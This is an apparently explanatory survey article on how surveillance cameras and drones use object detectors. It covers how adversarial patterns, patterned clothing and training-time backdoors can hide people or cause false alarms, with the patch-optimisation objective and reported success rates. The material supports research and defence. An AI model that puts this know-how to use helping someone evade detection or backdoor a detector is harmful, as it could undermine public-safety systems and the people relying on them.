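# Security of surveillance cameras and drones that rely on learned vision models

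## How cameras and drones detect, track and raise alarms

Surveillance cameras once did little more than record, but many now send their pictures to a neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled images to find people, vehicles or weapons. Other software turns the network's output into alarms. Drones carry networks of the same kind, and some use them to steer. Automated detection appeals to operators partly because they can have more cameras than their staff can watch. The Paris transport operator RATP has more than 14,000, according to the official evaluation of a French trial, available on the government's information site, Vie publique.

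Anyone who walks past such a camera supplies part of its input. A person can wear or carry an adversarial pattern, which is computed to make a vision model err and then printed on cloth, paper or another surface. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) surveys shirts, posters, glasses and flickering lamps made to cause such errors. How much harm an error does depends on the equipment and people around the model, so this section follows a single video frame from the lens to the police.

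### From the lens to the alarm

A sensor turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second. The camera then corrects colour and brightness, sharpens edges and compresses the result, which changes how a printed pattern and the rest of the scene appear. Night cameras may record heat as well as visible light, or instead of it. Later stages have no information about anything outside the picture. When a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, the gun never came into view of a camera running detection software, as the supplier, Omnilert, confirmed in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

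The frame then goes to the object detector, a trained network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class ("person", "handgun") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks boxes from more to less convincing, but it is not a reliable probability that the class is right. Many surveillance cameras run a version of YOLO, a family of openly available detectors, as Koebler reports in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (2026).

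Detectors tend to produce several boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much. The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes 100 pixels wide and 200 high, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their overlap is 0.67. A limit of 0.5 would delete the lower-scoring box. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step. The system also discards every detection that scores below the confidence threshold, and many programs do this first to reduce computation.

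The detector processes each frame separately, and the tracker then links detections of the same object from frame to frame. It predicts where each known object will be next, matches new boxes to those predictions by position and often by appearance, and gives each object a number. If an object goes undetected for a few frames, the tracker usually keeps its number in case the object is detected again.

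An alarm rule is then applied to the boxes and tracks. For the French trial around the 2024 Olympics, technicians drew detection zones in each camera's view and set alarm limits, such as the number of people per square metre, which are separate from the detector's confidence threshold. RATP spent ten days on this calibration before the Games. Operators used only fixed cameras, or cameras they could freeze, because when a camera turns or zooms, its zones drop out of view or shift onto places nobody meant to watch, and false alerts accumulate.

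A person then reviews the alarm. At RATP, operators in a separate room checked each alert, looked at neighbouring cameras and called the security post if the alert seemed real. The security post decided whether to send anyone. The alerts had no box or highlight to show what had triggered them. American gun-detection companies work differently. ZeroEyes, a supplier from the Philadelphia area, has staff in a remote operations centre whose screens stay blank until the software flags a gun. According to Undark, the staff validate the image and an alert goes to local police, a process said to take under five seconds.

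Under this arrangement, a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but is never shown an event the model misses. Someone will notice that event only if they happen to be watching the ordinary video or standing nearby.

None of these steps requires knowing who anybody is. An object detector reports that a person is present, and the tracker's "identity" is a serial number. Face recognition is a separate task that uses different models to compare measurements of a face with a stored collection of faces, so a shirt that defeats a person detector may have no effect on it. French law allowed object detection in the trial but banned face recognition.

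### When the box steers the aircraft

On a drone that follows a target, the flight controls also use the tracker's box. In a common design, the software compares the centre of the box with the centre of the image. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and the box is centred at 800, the drone turns right until the box is centred at 640, the middle of the image. The software uses the size of the box as a proxy for distance, so if the box is 150 pixels high and the setting is 200, the drone flies closer.

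A drone that follows a target steers by the box its tracker draws, so each box affects what the camera films next. If the drone follows the wrong box, it turns or flies away, and the real target may leave the frame permanently. A fixed camera that loses a person for a second still points at the same doorway, so the detector gets another chance. Reproducing the drone's failure requires a closed-loop test, in which the system acts on its own output, because recorded footage stays the same whatever the tracker does.

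Many police drones fly to an address while a pilot watches the video, so the steering problem arises only when the pilot hands control to an automatic follow function.

### Misses against false alarms

Raising the confidence threshold makes a detector miss more real guns, while lowering it causes more false alarms. In an invented example, five real guns pass a camera at a school entrance in one week, and the detector gives them scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.48 and 0.35. Five is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The detector also labels eight harmless objects, such as phones and umbrellas, as guns, with scores of 0.71, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44, 0.41, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.22.

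| Confidence threshold | Guns reported | Guns missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Lowering the threshold can add detected guns and false alarms, but it never removes either. Only a detector that separates the scores of guns from those of other objects more cleanly can both catch more guns and raise fewer false alarms.

In real schools, a larger share of alarms would be false than in the table, because guns are rare and harmless objects such as umbrellas are common. Suppose a district's cameras film 20,000 harmless objects a day, and one in 10,000 scores above 0.6 while five in 10,000 score above 0.4. Staff would then get two false alarms a day with the threshold at 0.6 and ten with it at 0.4, though the district may go years without a gun. Any false alarm can lead to harm. In Baltimore County, Maryland, police handcuffed a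 student after a false alarm over a bag of Doritos.

The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower the score to hide an object. To hide the gun that scored 0.66, a pattern has to lower the score by just over 0.06 if the threshold is 0.6, and by just over 0.26 if it is 0.4. Lowering the threshold makes a gun harder to hide, but it also makes it easier to get a harmless object reported as a gun.

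### Where these systems are in use

Federal statistics cited in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* show that 93% of American schools already have cameras, so adding detection is largely a matter of buying software. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that a quarter of respondents to a survey from March to May 2026 said their schools or districts use AI camera monitoring to detect threats or fights. Only 116 district leaders and 41 principals answered that question, so the true share could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. Omnilert told Undark that its gun detection runs in more than 600 schools across 50 districts. ZeroEyes's software is in schools and public places in 47 states, News From The States reports, and the Las Vegas area's transit agency uses it in all its transit centres.

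Legislation may soon add to demand. Education Week (2026) reported in March that lawmakers in at least three states were weighing bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Some of the resulting spending would go to walk-through scanners rather than camera systems. Evolv says its scanners screen 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. They detect concealed objects with electromagnetic fields, so a printed pattern does not affect them. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of the effectiveness of either kind of commercial AI weapons detection.

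In France, a decree of August 2023 listed eight kinds of event that software may flag in public video:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- people or vehicles moving against the normal direction
- entry into a closed or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- the start of a fire

At its largest, the 2024 trial covered about 800 cameras, 70 places and 30 events. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, used only four of the eight categories, which did not include weapons. The evaluation committee wrote that the software performs no behavioural analysis. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that opposes the technology, describes it as analysing behaviour to pick out suspects. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the committee treats someone lying on a station floor as a "situation"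 and La Quadrature du Net treats it as a "behaviour".

The law that La Quadrature du Net criticises extends the French scheme to 2030. It also allows the software to be used outside single events, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each use can last up to three months and can be renewed while the threat lasts. The state left drones out of the 2024 trial because it judged the technology too immature. They may be included in future, since a government amendment in the Assemblée nationale to continue the scheme until the end of 2030 contains a rule on authorisations for cameras mounted on aircraft.

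American police have moved faster with drones. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire services, held the federal waivers they need to run drones as first responders, according to records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF. The Federal Aviation Administration had granted only 976 such waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the procedure. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* reports more than 950 drone waivers in the following eight months. Not every agency with a waiver has started a programme. These counts also do not show how many of the drones follow targets by themselves, though The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* describes drones that can follow one vehicle across a city.

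### What an attacker may want, and know

In a hiding attack, the system misses an object that is present. In a false-detection attack, it reports an object that is absent or gives an object the wrong class. A false-detection attack can also have the effect of hiding an object, since a person labeled as a dog won't trigger an alarm rule for people. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim for one chosen wrong class from attacks that succeed with any wrong class. False detections can also make a real alarm hard to notice among dozens of false ones.

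A third aim is to hijack a track, so that the ID number assigned to one person or car passes to another object. The system can then follow the wrong target even if the detector finds every object correctly. On a drone, the track also determines where the aircraft flies. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that this kind of error can matter more than a missed detection in systems meant to follow people over time.

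Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model itself and can calculate how each small change to a pattern moves the score. In a black-box attack, they can only observe how the model behaves, for instance by buying the same camera and testing patterns on it. Someone facing a police camera often can't do even that, because the alarms appear on a screen in a locked room and the police may not name their software, as in Berlin. They can still attempt a transfer attack, in which they compute a pattern on a public model and hope it also works on the unknown one. White-box results from a laboratory are therefore a poor guide to what such an attacker could achieve.

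All of this is separate from breaking into the camera's network. The French operators encrypted video that crossed public networks, isolated their servers and logged who used them, and SNCF had its platform audited. These measures keep out an intruder who wants to steal or replace the video. They don't protect against a pattern in front of the lens, because the camera records it as genuine video of a real scene. An intruder who controls the feed could loop yesterday's footage and would hardly need to deceive the model.

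### Counting successes

Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its goal, but the result depends on whether a trial is a frame, a sequence or a flight. For example, a person might cross a camera's view in ten seconds, at ten frames a second, wearing a pattern that hides them in 70 of the 100 frames. Measured per frame, the attack succeeds 70% of the time. If the alarm requires five detections in a row, it sounds and the attack fails when the 30 frames with a detection are consecutive, but it never sounds when they are scattered in ones and twos, so the attack succeeds. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that isolated per-frame tests cannot reliably establish how robust a surveillance system is.

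Counting per sequence, meaning one pass in front of one camera, removes that ambiguity if the study states its alarm rule. Public safety depends on the whole event, in which somebody brings a weapon into a building past several cameras and staff either respond in time or do not. If a pattern defeats each of four cameras in 80% of passes, and the cameras fail independently, it defeats all four only 41% of the time. Cameras running the same model on the same shirt will not fail independently, so the real figure is between 41% and 80%. More cameras help an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm, because only one has to err for long enough to trigger the rule. A pattern that fails in most frames may therefore still bring the police.

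## Why a learned detector can be deceived

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can find an adversarial pattern with the same mathematics that trained the detector. A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The set of calculated effects is called the gradient. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and instead calculates the gradient for the pixels of a pattern, which shows how to change each pixel to lower the score for "person".

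### Computing a pattern

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed patch to hide people from a detector. Their program started with random colours, pasted the pattern onto people in photographs, ran the detector, adjusted the pattern's pixels and began again. Nguyen and colleagues describe modern physical attacks as variations on one objective, with one part for deceiving the model and another for surviving the physical world. For a hiding attack, the attacker chooses the pattern *p* that minimises

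E[ maxᵢ sᵢ(x, t(p)) ] + α · N(p) + β · V(p)

Here *x* is a photograph of a person, *t* is a random change to the pattern's angle, size and light, and *sᵢ* is the score the detector gives candidate box *i* once the changed pattern is in the photograph. E is the average over many photographs and many random changes. The attacker wants to make the detector's highest confidence in the person as low as possible on average, with a penalty for patterns that would not survive printing.

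The penalty has two parts, N and V. N adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns over fine speckle that a printer or a distant camera would lose. *AdvReal* (2025), which describes a method for computing patterns for clothing, adds that smoothness keeps the pattern from fitting one model too closely. The attacker sets the weights of the two parts, α and β, by trial and error.

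An attacker needs the model itself to compute the gradient, but some attacks don't use the gradient. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes one that needs only the scores a detector returns.

### Averaging over views

Early attacks relied on tiny changes computed for one exact image. Some still worked when researchers printed the altered image and photographed it almost straight on, but changing the angle or light usually made them fail. It was therefore reasonable to conclude that real systems were safe.

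Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, removed much of that reassurance with a method called expectation over transformation, the averaging in the formula above. At each step the program applies a new batch of random rotations, sizes, lighting conditions and camera noise to the pattern and averages the gradients. A pixel change that helps at one angle but hurts at the others tends to cancel out, while one that helps at most angles accumulates. The method also works for solid objects, because each pixel in a simple computer rendering is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, and the program can calculate a gradient through that sum.

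The researchers tested the attack on a classifier, a network that gives a whole image one label. They applied 1,000 random transformations to each of 1,000 altered photographs, and the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen 96.4% of the time on average. The average was 83.4% for 200 simulated solid objects. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in ten.

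With this method, an attacker who wants a pattern to work under more conditions generally has to make it more conspicuous. That matters less for a shirt than for an image that must look unaltered, because people already wear boldly patterned shirts. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for conditions outside the range they averaged over.

### Every box or just one

A hiding attack may have to change more boxes than a false-detection attack, which needs to change only one. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides a picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell, each with its own score. A picture 416 pixels square therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. A person 96 pixels wide and 224 high covers about 21 cells, or 105 candidates. Most of these score low even without an attack, but several may fit the person well enough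 to pass the confidence threshold.

If a pattern lowers the score of only the highest-scoring candidate box around a person, non-maximum suppression keeps the next-highest box instead, and the system still reports a person. A hiding attack has to push the score of every candidate box below the threshold. Its objective therefore contains a maximum, so that once the program has lowered the highest score, it next lowers the score of whichever box is now highest.

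A false-detection attack needs only one candidate to score above the threshold. The attacker picks a box and a class and maximises that single score, again averaged over views. The pattern can hang on a wall, where it doesn't have to outweigh the evidence of a real person. False detections still aren't easy to produce, because training also teaches detectors to give low scores to ordinary background, and an alarm rule may require the false box to last for several frames.

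YOLOv2 gives each candidate detection an objectness score, which estimates whether any object is there, and a separate score for each class. A hiding attack can therefore also target the class score. When Thys and colleagues included that score in the attack's objective, one pattern came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's "teddy bear" score seemed to outweigh its "person" score. Lowering objectness alone hid more people than including the class score did.

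### Many small changes that add up

Researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial patterns exist, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). The oldest of the main explanations comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which begins with a linear model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are *n* inputs and the weights have an average size of *m*. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the output moves by ε × *m* × *n*. Because an image has so many inputs, shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

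A colour picture 640 pixels square contains 1,228,800 numbers. Suppose a detector multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.001 and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every number in the direction that raises the output, by 1/255 of its range (the smallest step an ordinary image file can record), the output rises by about 4.8. That is enough to raise a typical confidence score from 0.08 to 0.92. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the output by only about 0.004. This is why a detector can work with a noisy camera and still fail on a designed pattern. A printed patch covers fewer pixels but can change each of them much more. With the same weights, a patch 100 pixels square that shifts its 30,000 numbers by half their range would move the output by 15.

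Designers build real networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried an attack that treats the network as linear and alters the image in a single step. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack made large changes to the pixels, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits.

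The same reasoning explains some false detections. A linear model's output grows more extreme the further an input lies from anything in the training data, so a meaningless input can get a high score. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a digit classifier, it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a confidence above 0.5. That classifier had to choose one of ten digits, but a version that scored each digit separately, which is closer to the way many detectors work, still made this error on 68% of the images.

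In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) directly tested the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they behave as one linear function in one region of possible images and as another in the next. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated every boundary on the straight line between the two and found many. This line usually crossed more boundaries than a line of equal length in a random direction, and the gradient along it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include attacked ones with correct labels, were more linear than ordinary networks, which also counts against this explanation.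 The linear explanation therefore fails as a full account of deep networks, although the addition of many small effects remains a plausible part of the cause and the one-step attack does work.

### Features that predict well but mean little to people

Another explanation places the cause in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the correlation survives any small change an attacker may make, and non-robust if such a change can destroy or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture that correlates with dogs as readily as it uses ears and tails.

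The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each photograph slightly until an existing network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection would show a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently matched the wrong class. The new network still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned to do this from the slight alterations, so they must contain real information about the classes.

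Unlike the linear account, this explains why a network with excellent test results can be so easy to attack, because the brittle features help produce those results. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite a researcher who constructed some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness only in supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled images, and argues that a truly useful feature should also help in other kinds of learning. Calling the features "meaningless to people" is also too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and they did well above chance for most of the images.

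More recent work studies superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all be independent. If two features point in directions 80 degrees apart, activating one at strength 1 raises the reading of the other by 0.17. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this overlap does little harm. But an attacker can activate ten features at half strength, each 80 degrees from a target feature, and raise the target's reading by 0.87 without activating the target itself.

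In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested whether this interference makes small artificial networks vulnerable to attack. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer near the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between features closely predicted the form of successful attacks (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between classes at the output can't be the only cause of vulnerability, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause it.

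In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this idea with non-robust features. Adversarial training made an artificial network with 100 features drop exactly the 70 that were non-robust. However, Elimadi had made the robust features 30 times as strong as the rest, so the experiment may show only that adversarial training discards weak features. All of these experiments used classifiers or artificial networks, and none tested whether the results apply to object detectors.

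### Why patterns transfer, and why only partly

Each explanation also suggests why attacks transfer, meaning that an attack built for one model can fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples fill broad regions, so a pattern only has to push in roughly the right direction, and models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar directions. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared brittle features. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. In the artificial networks of Stevinson and colleagues, transfer depended on how strongly the training data constrained the arrangement of features. Transfer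 was 5% when the data left the arrangement free, 33% when the data partly constrained it, and 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

Whether an attack on one network also works on another depends in part on what the attacker changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that two networks can give identical answers while representing images differently inside. An attack on the input then works on both, but an attack on one network's internal numbers generally does not. Anyone in front of a camera is changing the input, so these internal differences are no reason to expect the attack to fail.

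Alterations computed on one model transfer only partly to others because the program lowers the score in whatever way works on that model, including by exploiting its peculiarities. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that alterations computed on ordinary classifiers concentrate on small local details and tend to work only on one model, while those computed on adversarially trained classifiers transfer better. The teddy-bear pattern is also less likely to work on a detector that was not trained on teddy bears.

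Detectors also differ in design. YOLO predicts all its boxes in one pass, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies each of them, and D-DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the picture to each other. *AdvSerial* (2026) measured attack success rates between these families with patches meant to hide pedestrians:

| Patch computed on | Tested on | Attack success rate |
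|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |

The study attributes the drop between families to differences in how the detectors produce boxes and in their training objectives. None of the explanations above predicts these figures, least of all the gap between the last two rows.

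Other results on transfer between models are inconsistent. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy only from 36.88 to 33.62 on a 100-point scale. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports success rates between 40.04% and 99.97% for patches designed against an older type of network and tested on different transformer classifiers, but leaves a comparison with random-noise patches to future work. That comparison matters because any patch covers part of a person, and in the tests by Thys and colleagues, plain noise alone reduced detections by about 13%. Transfer evidently depends on the method and the pair of models, so an attacker who doesn't know the target model can't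 tell in advance how well a patch will transfer.

### Corrupting the detector during training

An attacker with access to a detector's training can also plant a weakness, called a backdoor. The attacker adds training images that contain a chosen trigger and have false labels, and the finished detector works normally until the trigger appears. *BadDet+* (2026) lists backdoors that make the detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there or assign objects to the wrong class. Triggers edited into digital images often fail in front of a real camera, so researchers have turned to ordinary objects such as a T-shirt or a basketball. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug, inserting views of it from several sides into the training images at many positions and sizes so that the trigger works at varying distances. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on detector backdoors as still at an early stage. A passer-by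 can't plant a backdoor, because doing so requires access to the training data or the supply of models. However, a buyer who tests the finished detector on ordinary footage would probably not notice one.

### From the objective to a real street

We can't predict from theory how often an attack will succeed on a real street. The attacker optimises a pattern's average performance over the conditions they chose to simulate, whereas a camera above a doorway films almost everybody from the same height and angle, in whatever weather there is. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* warns that success averaged over simulated changes can diverge from success in the plain camera view. A pattern might work in 80% of simulations and fail at that one doorway nearly every time, or the reverse. Some defences have mathematical guarantees against patches, but these hold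 under stated assumptions and don't estimate how often people will get past a camera.

Methods with the same aim can also produce printed patterns that differ widely in effectiveness. In *AdvReal*'s physical tests against one detector, YOLOv12, its own method succeeded in 70.13% of trials on average, and two earlier methods succeeded in 21.65% and 19.70%. *AdvReal* was testing its own method, which is a reason for caution about the size of the gap. Even results from an independent test would apply only to the people, distances and lighting in that test. Estimating the success rate on a particular street would require footage of people wearing the pattern there, processed with the operator's own model, confidence threshold and alarm rule.

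## Experiments with patterned clothing in front of fixed cameras

In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium made a patch from a sheet of cardboard about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of the body. They knew of no earlier attempt to hide people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs used in earlier experiments. They pasted the pattern digitally onto people in a standard collection of pedestrian photographs and ran YOLOv2 with a confidence threshold of 0.4. The detector still found 26.46% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. Random noise reduced detections by only about 13%, so the design caused most of the loss.

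Thys and colleagues tested a printed copy much less rigorously. They filmed people holding the cardboard and judged that it worked quite well, but they did not report a count of frames. The holder had to keep it near the middle of the body, where the program had always placed it, and the pattern transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. They predicted that a T-shirt designed with a good simulation of cloth could make its wearer virtually invisible to cameras running YOLO, and much of the later research has been an attempt to make such a shirt.

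### Cloth, distance and viewing angle

Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles and stretches as its wearer moves. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) measured the effect. A flat patch printed on a T-shirt hid moving people from YOLOv2 in 18% of trials. A pattern computed with simulated wrinkles succeeded in 57%, compared with 74% in a digital test.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports that printed sweatshirts had about 50% success against the same detector but transferred poorly to others. In that study, simulated wrinkles made transfer worse. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern that fits a known detector more closely can work less well on an unknown one. Printed posters worked against another detector, FCOS, but the sweatshirts mostly failed against it, possibly because they looked more like the clothing in its training pictures.

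Distance weakens a pattern because the camera records it in less detail. In *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), the success rate peaked at 100% with the wearer 2 metres from the camera, was 99% at 3 metres, and fell at 4 metres. On a camera that records 1,920 pixels across an angle of about 88 degrees, a print 40 centimetres wide covers about 133 pixels at 3 metres but only 13 at 30 metres. Many detectors shrink the frame to 640 pixels across to save computation, which would leave the print at 30 metres about four pixels wide, too narrow to hold any fine design.

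A print on the chest also does nothing when the camera sees the wearer's back. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) notes that success can drop drastically as the viewing angle changes. Later designers have covered whole garments. The clothing in *AdvTiles* (2026) succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles around a full circle. The success rate of AdvCaT, an earlier adversarial camouflage, varied widely with the angle. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so a busy print is not enough by itself.

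Camera height also matters. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated cameras angled down at between 40 and 70 degrees. At 40 degrees, AdvCaT hid its wearer in 21% of frames, three other earlier designs did so in between 7% and 67%, and their own design did so in 87%. They ran this comparison only in simulation because they could not control the angle precisely enough in real filming.

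### Patterns that look like ordinary pictures

Most patterns that fool a camera are garish and may attract a guard's attention. Designers have therefore restricted the pattern to images that look natural, such as a picture of a dog, but this rules out many of the patterns that would lower the detector's score most.

In the 2026 paper *Diff-NAT*, Yan, Zou and colleagues tried to reduce that drawback by letting the program choose what the picture shows as well as how it looks. They asked 45 people to pick the four most natural-looking patterns from a set of 16. Their best pattern got 34 votes, and the next best got 17. In digital tests, their method also lowered YOLOv2's average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false boxes on a 100-point scale, to 4.37, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier natural-looking pattern.

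The vote measured which patterns people preferred in a line-up of pictures. It did not test whether a guard would notice one on somebody's chest. The detectors in the study are also old (YOLOv2 to YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN).

### The same pattern through six cameras

Cameras from different manufacturers process pictures differently before they reach the detector, and designers of patterns had mostly ignored this. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones. One participant carried a printed patch and another carried nothing. The researchers took 20 pictures per camera for each patch and ran YOLOv5 on them.

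The method of Thys and colleagues succeeded in 35% of pictures from one camera, none from one of the phones, and 10% to 20% from the other four devices. Random noise never succeeded. Wei and colleagues then added a simulated camera to the design process, alternating between a program that adjusted the pattern to hide the person and another that adjusted the camera's processing to reveal them. The resulting patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of pictures on every device, compared with 55% to 85% for the same method without the simulated camera.

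They also tested some countermeasures. JPEG compression, which many cameras apply anyway, barely affected the full method and raised the success of two weaker versions from about 70% to about 90%. Retraining the detector on pictures containing the patch worked far better, cutting the attack's success from 95.8% to zero while lowering average precision on ordinary pictures by less than half a point. However, the retrained detector was tested on the patches it had trained on and similar ones, which is a much easier test than an adaptive attack.

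Results vary between studies partly because the studies count successful attacks differently. Wei and colleagues treat an attack as failed if the detector draws any box on the person, even one that covers half the body. By that rule, T-SEA, a well-known earlier method, succeeded in at most 5% of their pictures. T-SEA had looked strong in digital tests partly because it made the detector draw several poor boxes on one person, which lowers average precision without hiding the person.

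### Filming from a pole

Public cameras usually look down from a pole or ceiling, and *AdvSerial* tested clothing designed for that view. The researchers mounted a commercial surveillance camera 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, and filmed outdoors at distances of 5 to 30 metres. They report a 74.8% attack success rate against YOLOv5, a detector they had used to compute the pattern. Mean confidence that a person was present fell from 84.30% to 39.38%.

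Each trial in that figure is one image. The detector's confidence fell below 0.5 in 392 of 525 images of people in the patterned clothing. An operator with a lower confidence threshold would therefore have detected more of these people. Elsewhere in its physical tests, *AdvSerial* also counts an attack as successful if the detector gives the wrong class or if its box has an overlap of 0.5 or less with the person's true outline. A box around only the head and chest could then count as a success, although the system would still report a person. Wei and colleagues would count this as a failed attack.

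The researchers also made ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, in which people stood, turned, swung their arms, walked, ran and crept. They compared several designs by how often YOLOv5 still detected the wearer:

| Clothing | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A natural-looking pattern | 75.42% | 85.34% | 82.51% |
| The all-over pattern of 2022 | 8.42% | 53.28% | 48.93% |
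| *AdvReal* | 14.36% | 57.35% | 41.76% |
| *AdvSerial* | 8.73% | 35.63% | 15.82% |

The column for walking matters most because people in front of a camera are usually walking, and every patterned garment hid its wearer least well there. *AdvSerial* attributes this to moving limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's shape. That is plausible for walking, but runners move their limbs even more and the detector found them less often. The natural-looking pattern barely hid anyone, which supports the trade-off that Yan and colleagues describe.

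Success also depended on the angle from which the camera saw the wearer. With the camera 3 metres away, success against YOLOv5 was above 80% from the front and sides but lower from some angles behind. Against two older detectors, it dropped almost to zero in a few rear views. Someone who walks past a camera and then away from it will show it several of these views within seconds.

At longer distances, the detectors got worse at finding people in the patterned clothing, which seems to contradict the result from *3D Invisible Cloak*. Distance probably removes detail from both the person and the pattern. A faraway person already scores close to the detection threshold, so a weakened pattern may still push the score below it. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 metres of reliable range even when people wore ordinary clothes.

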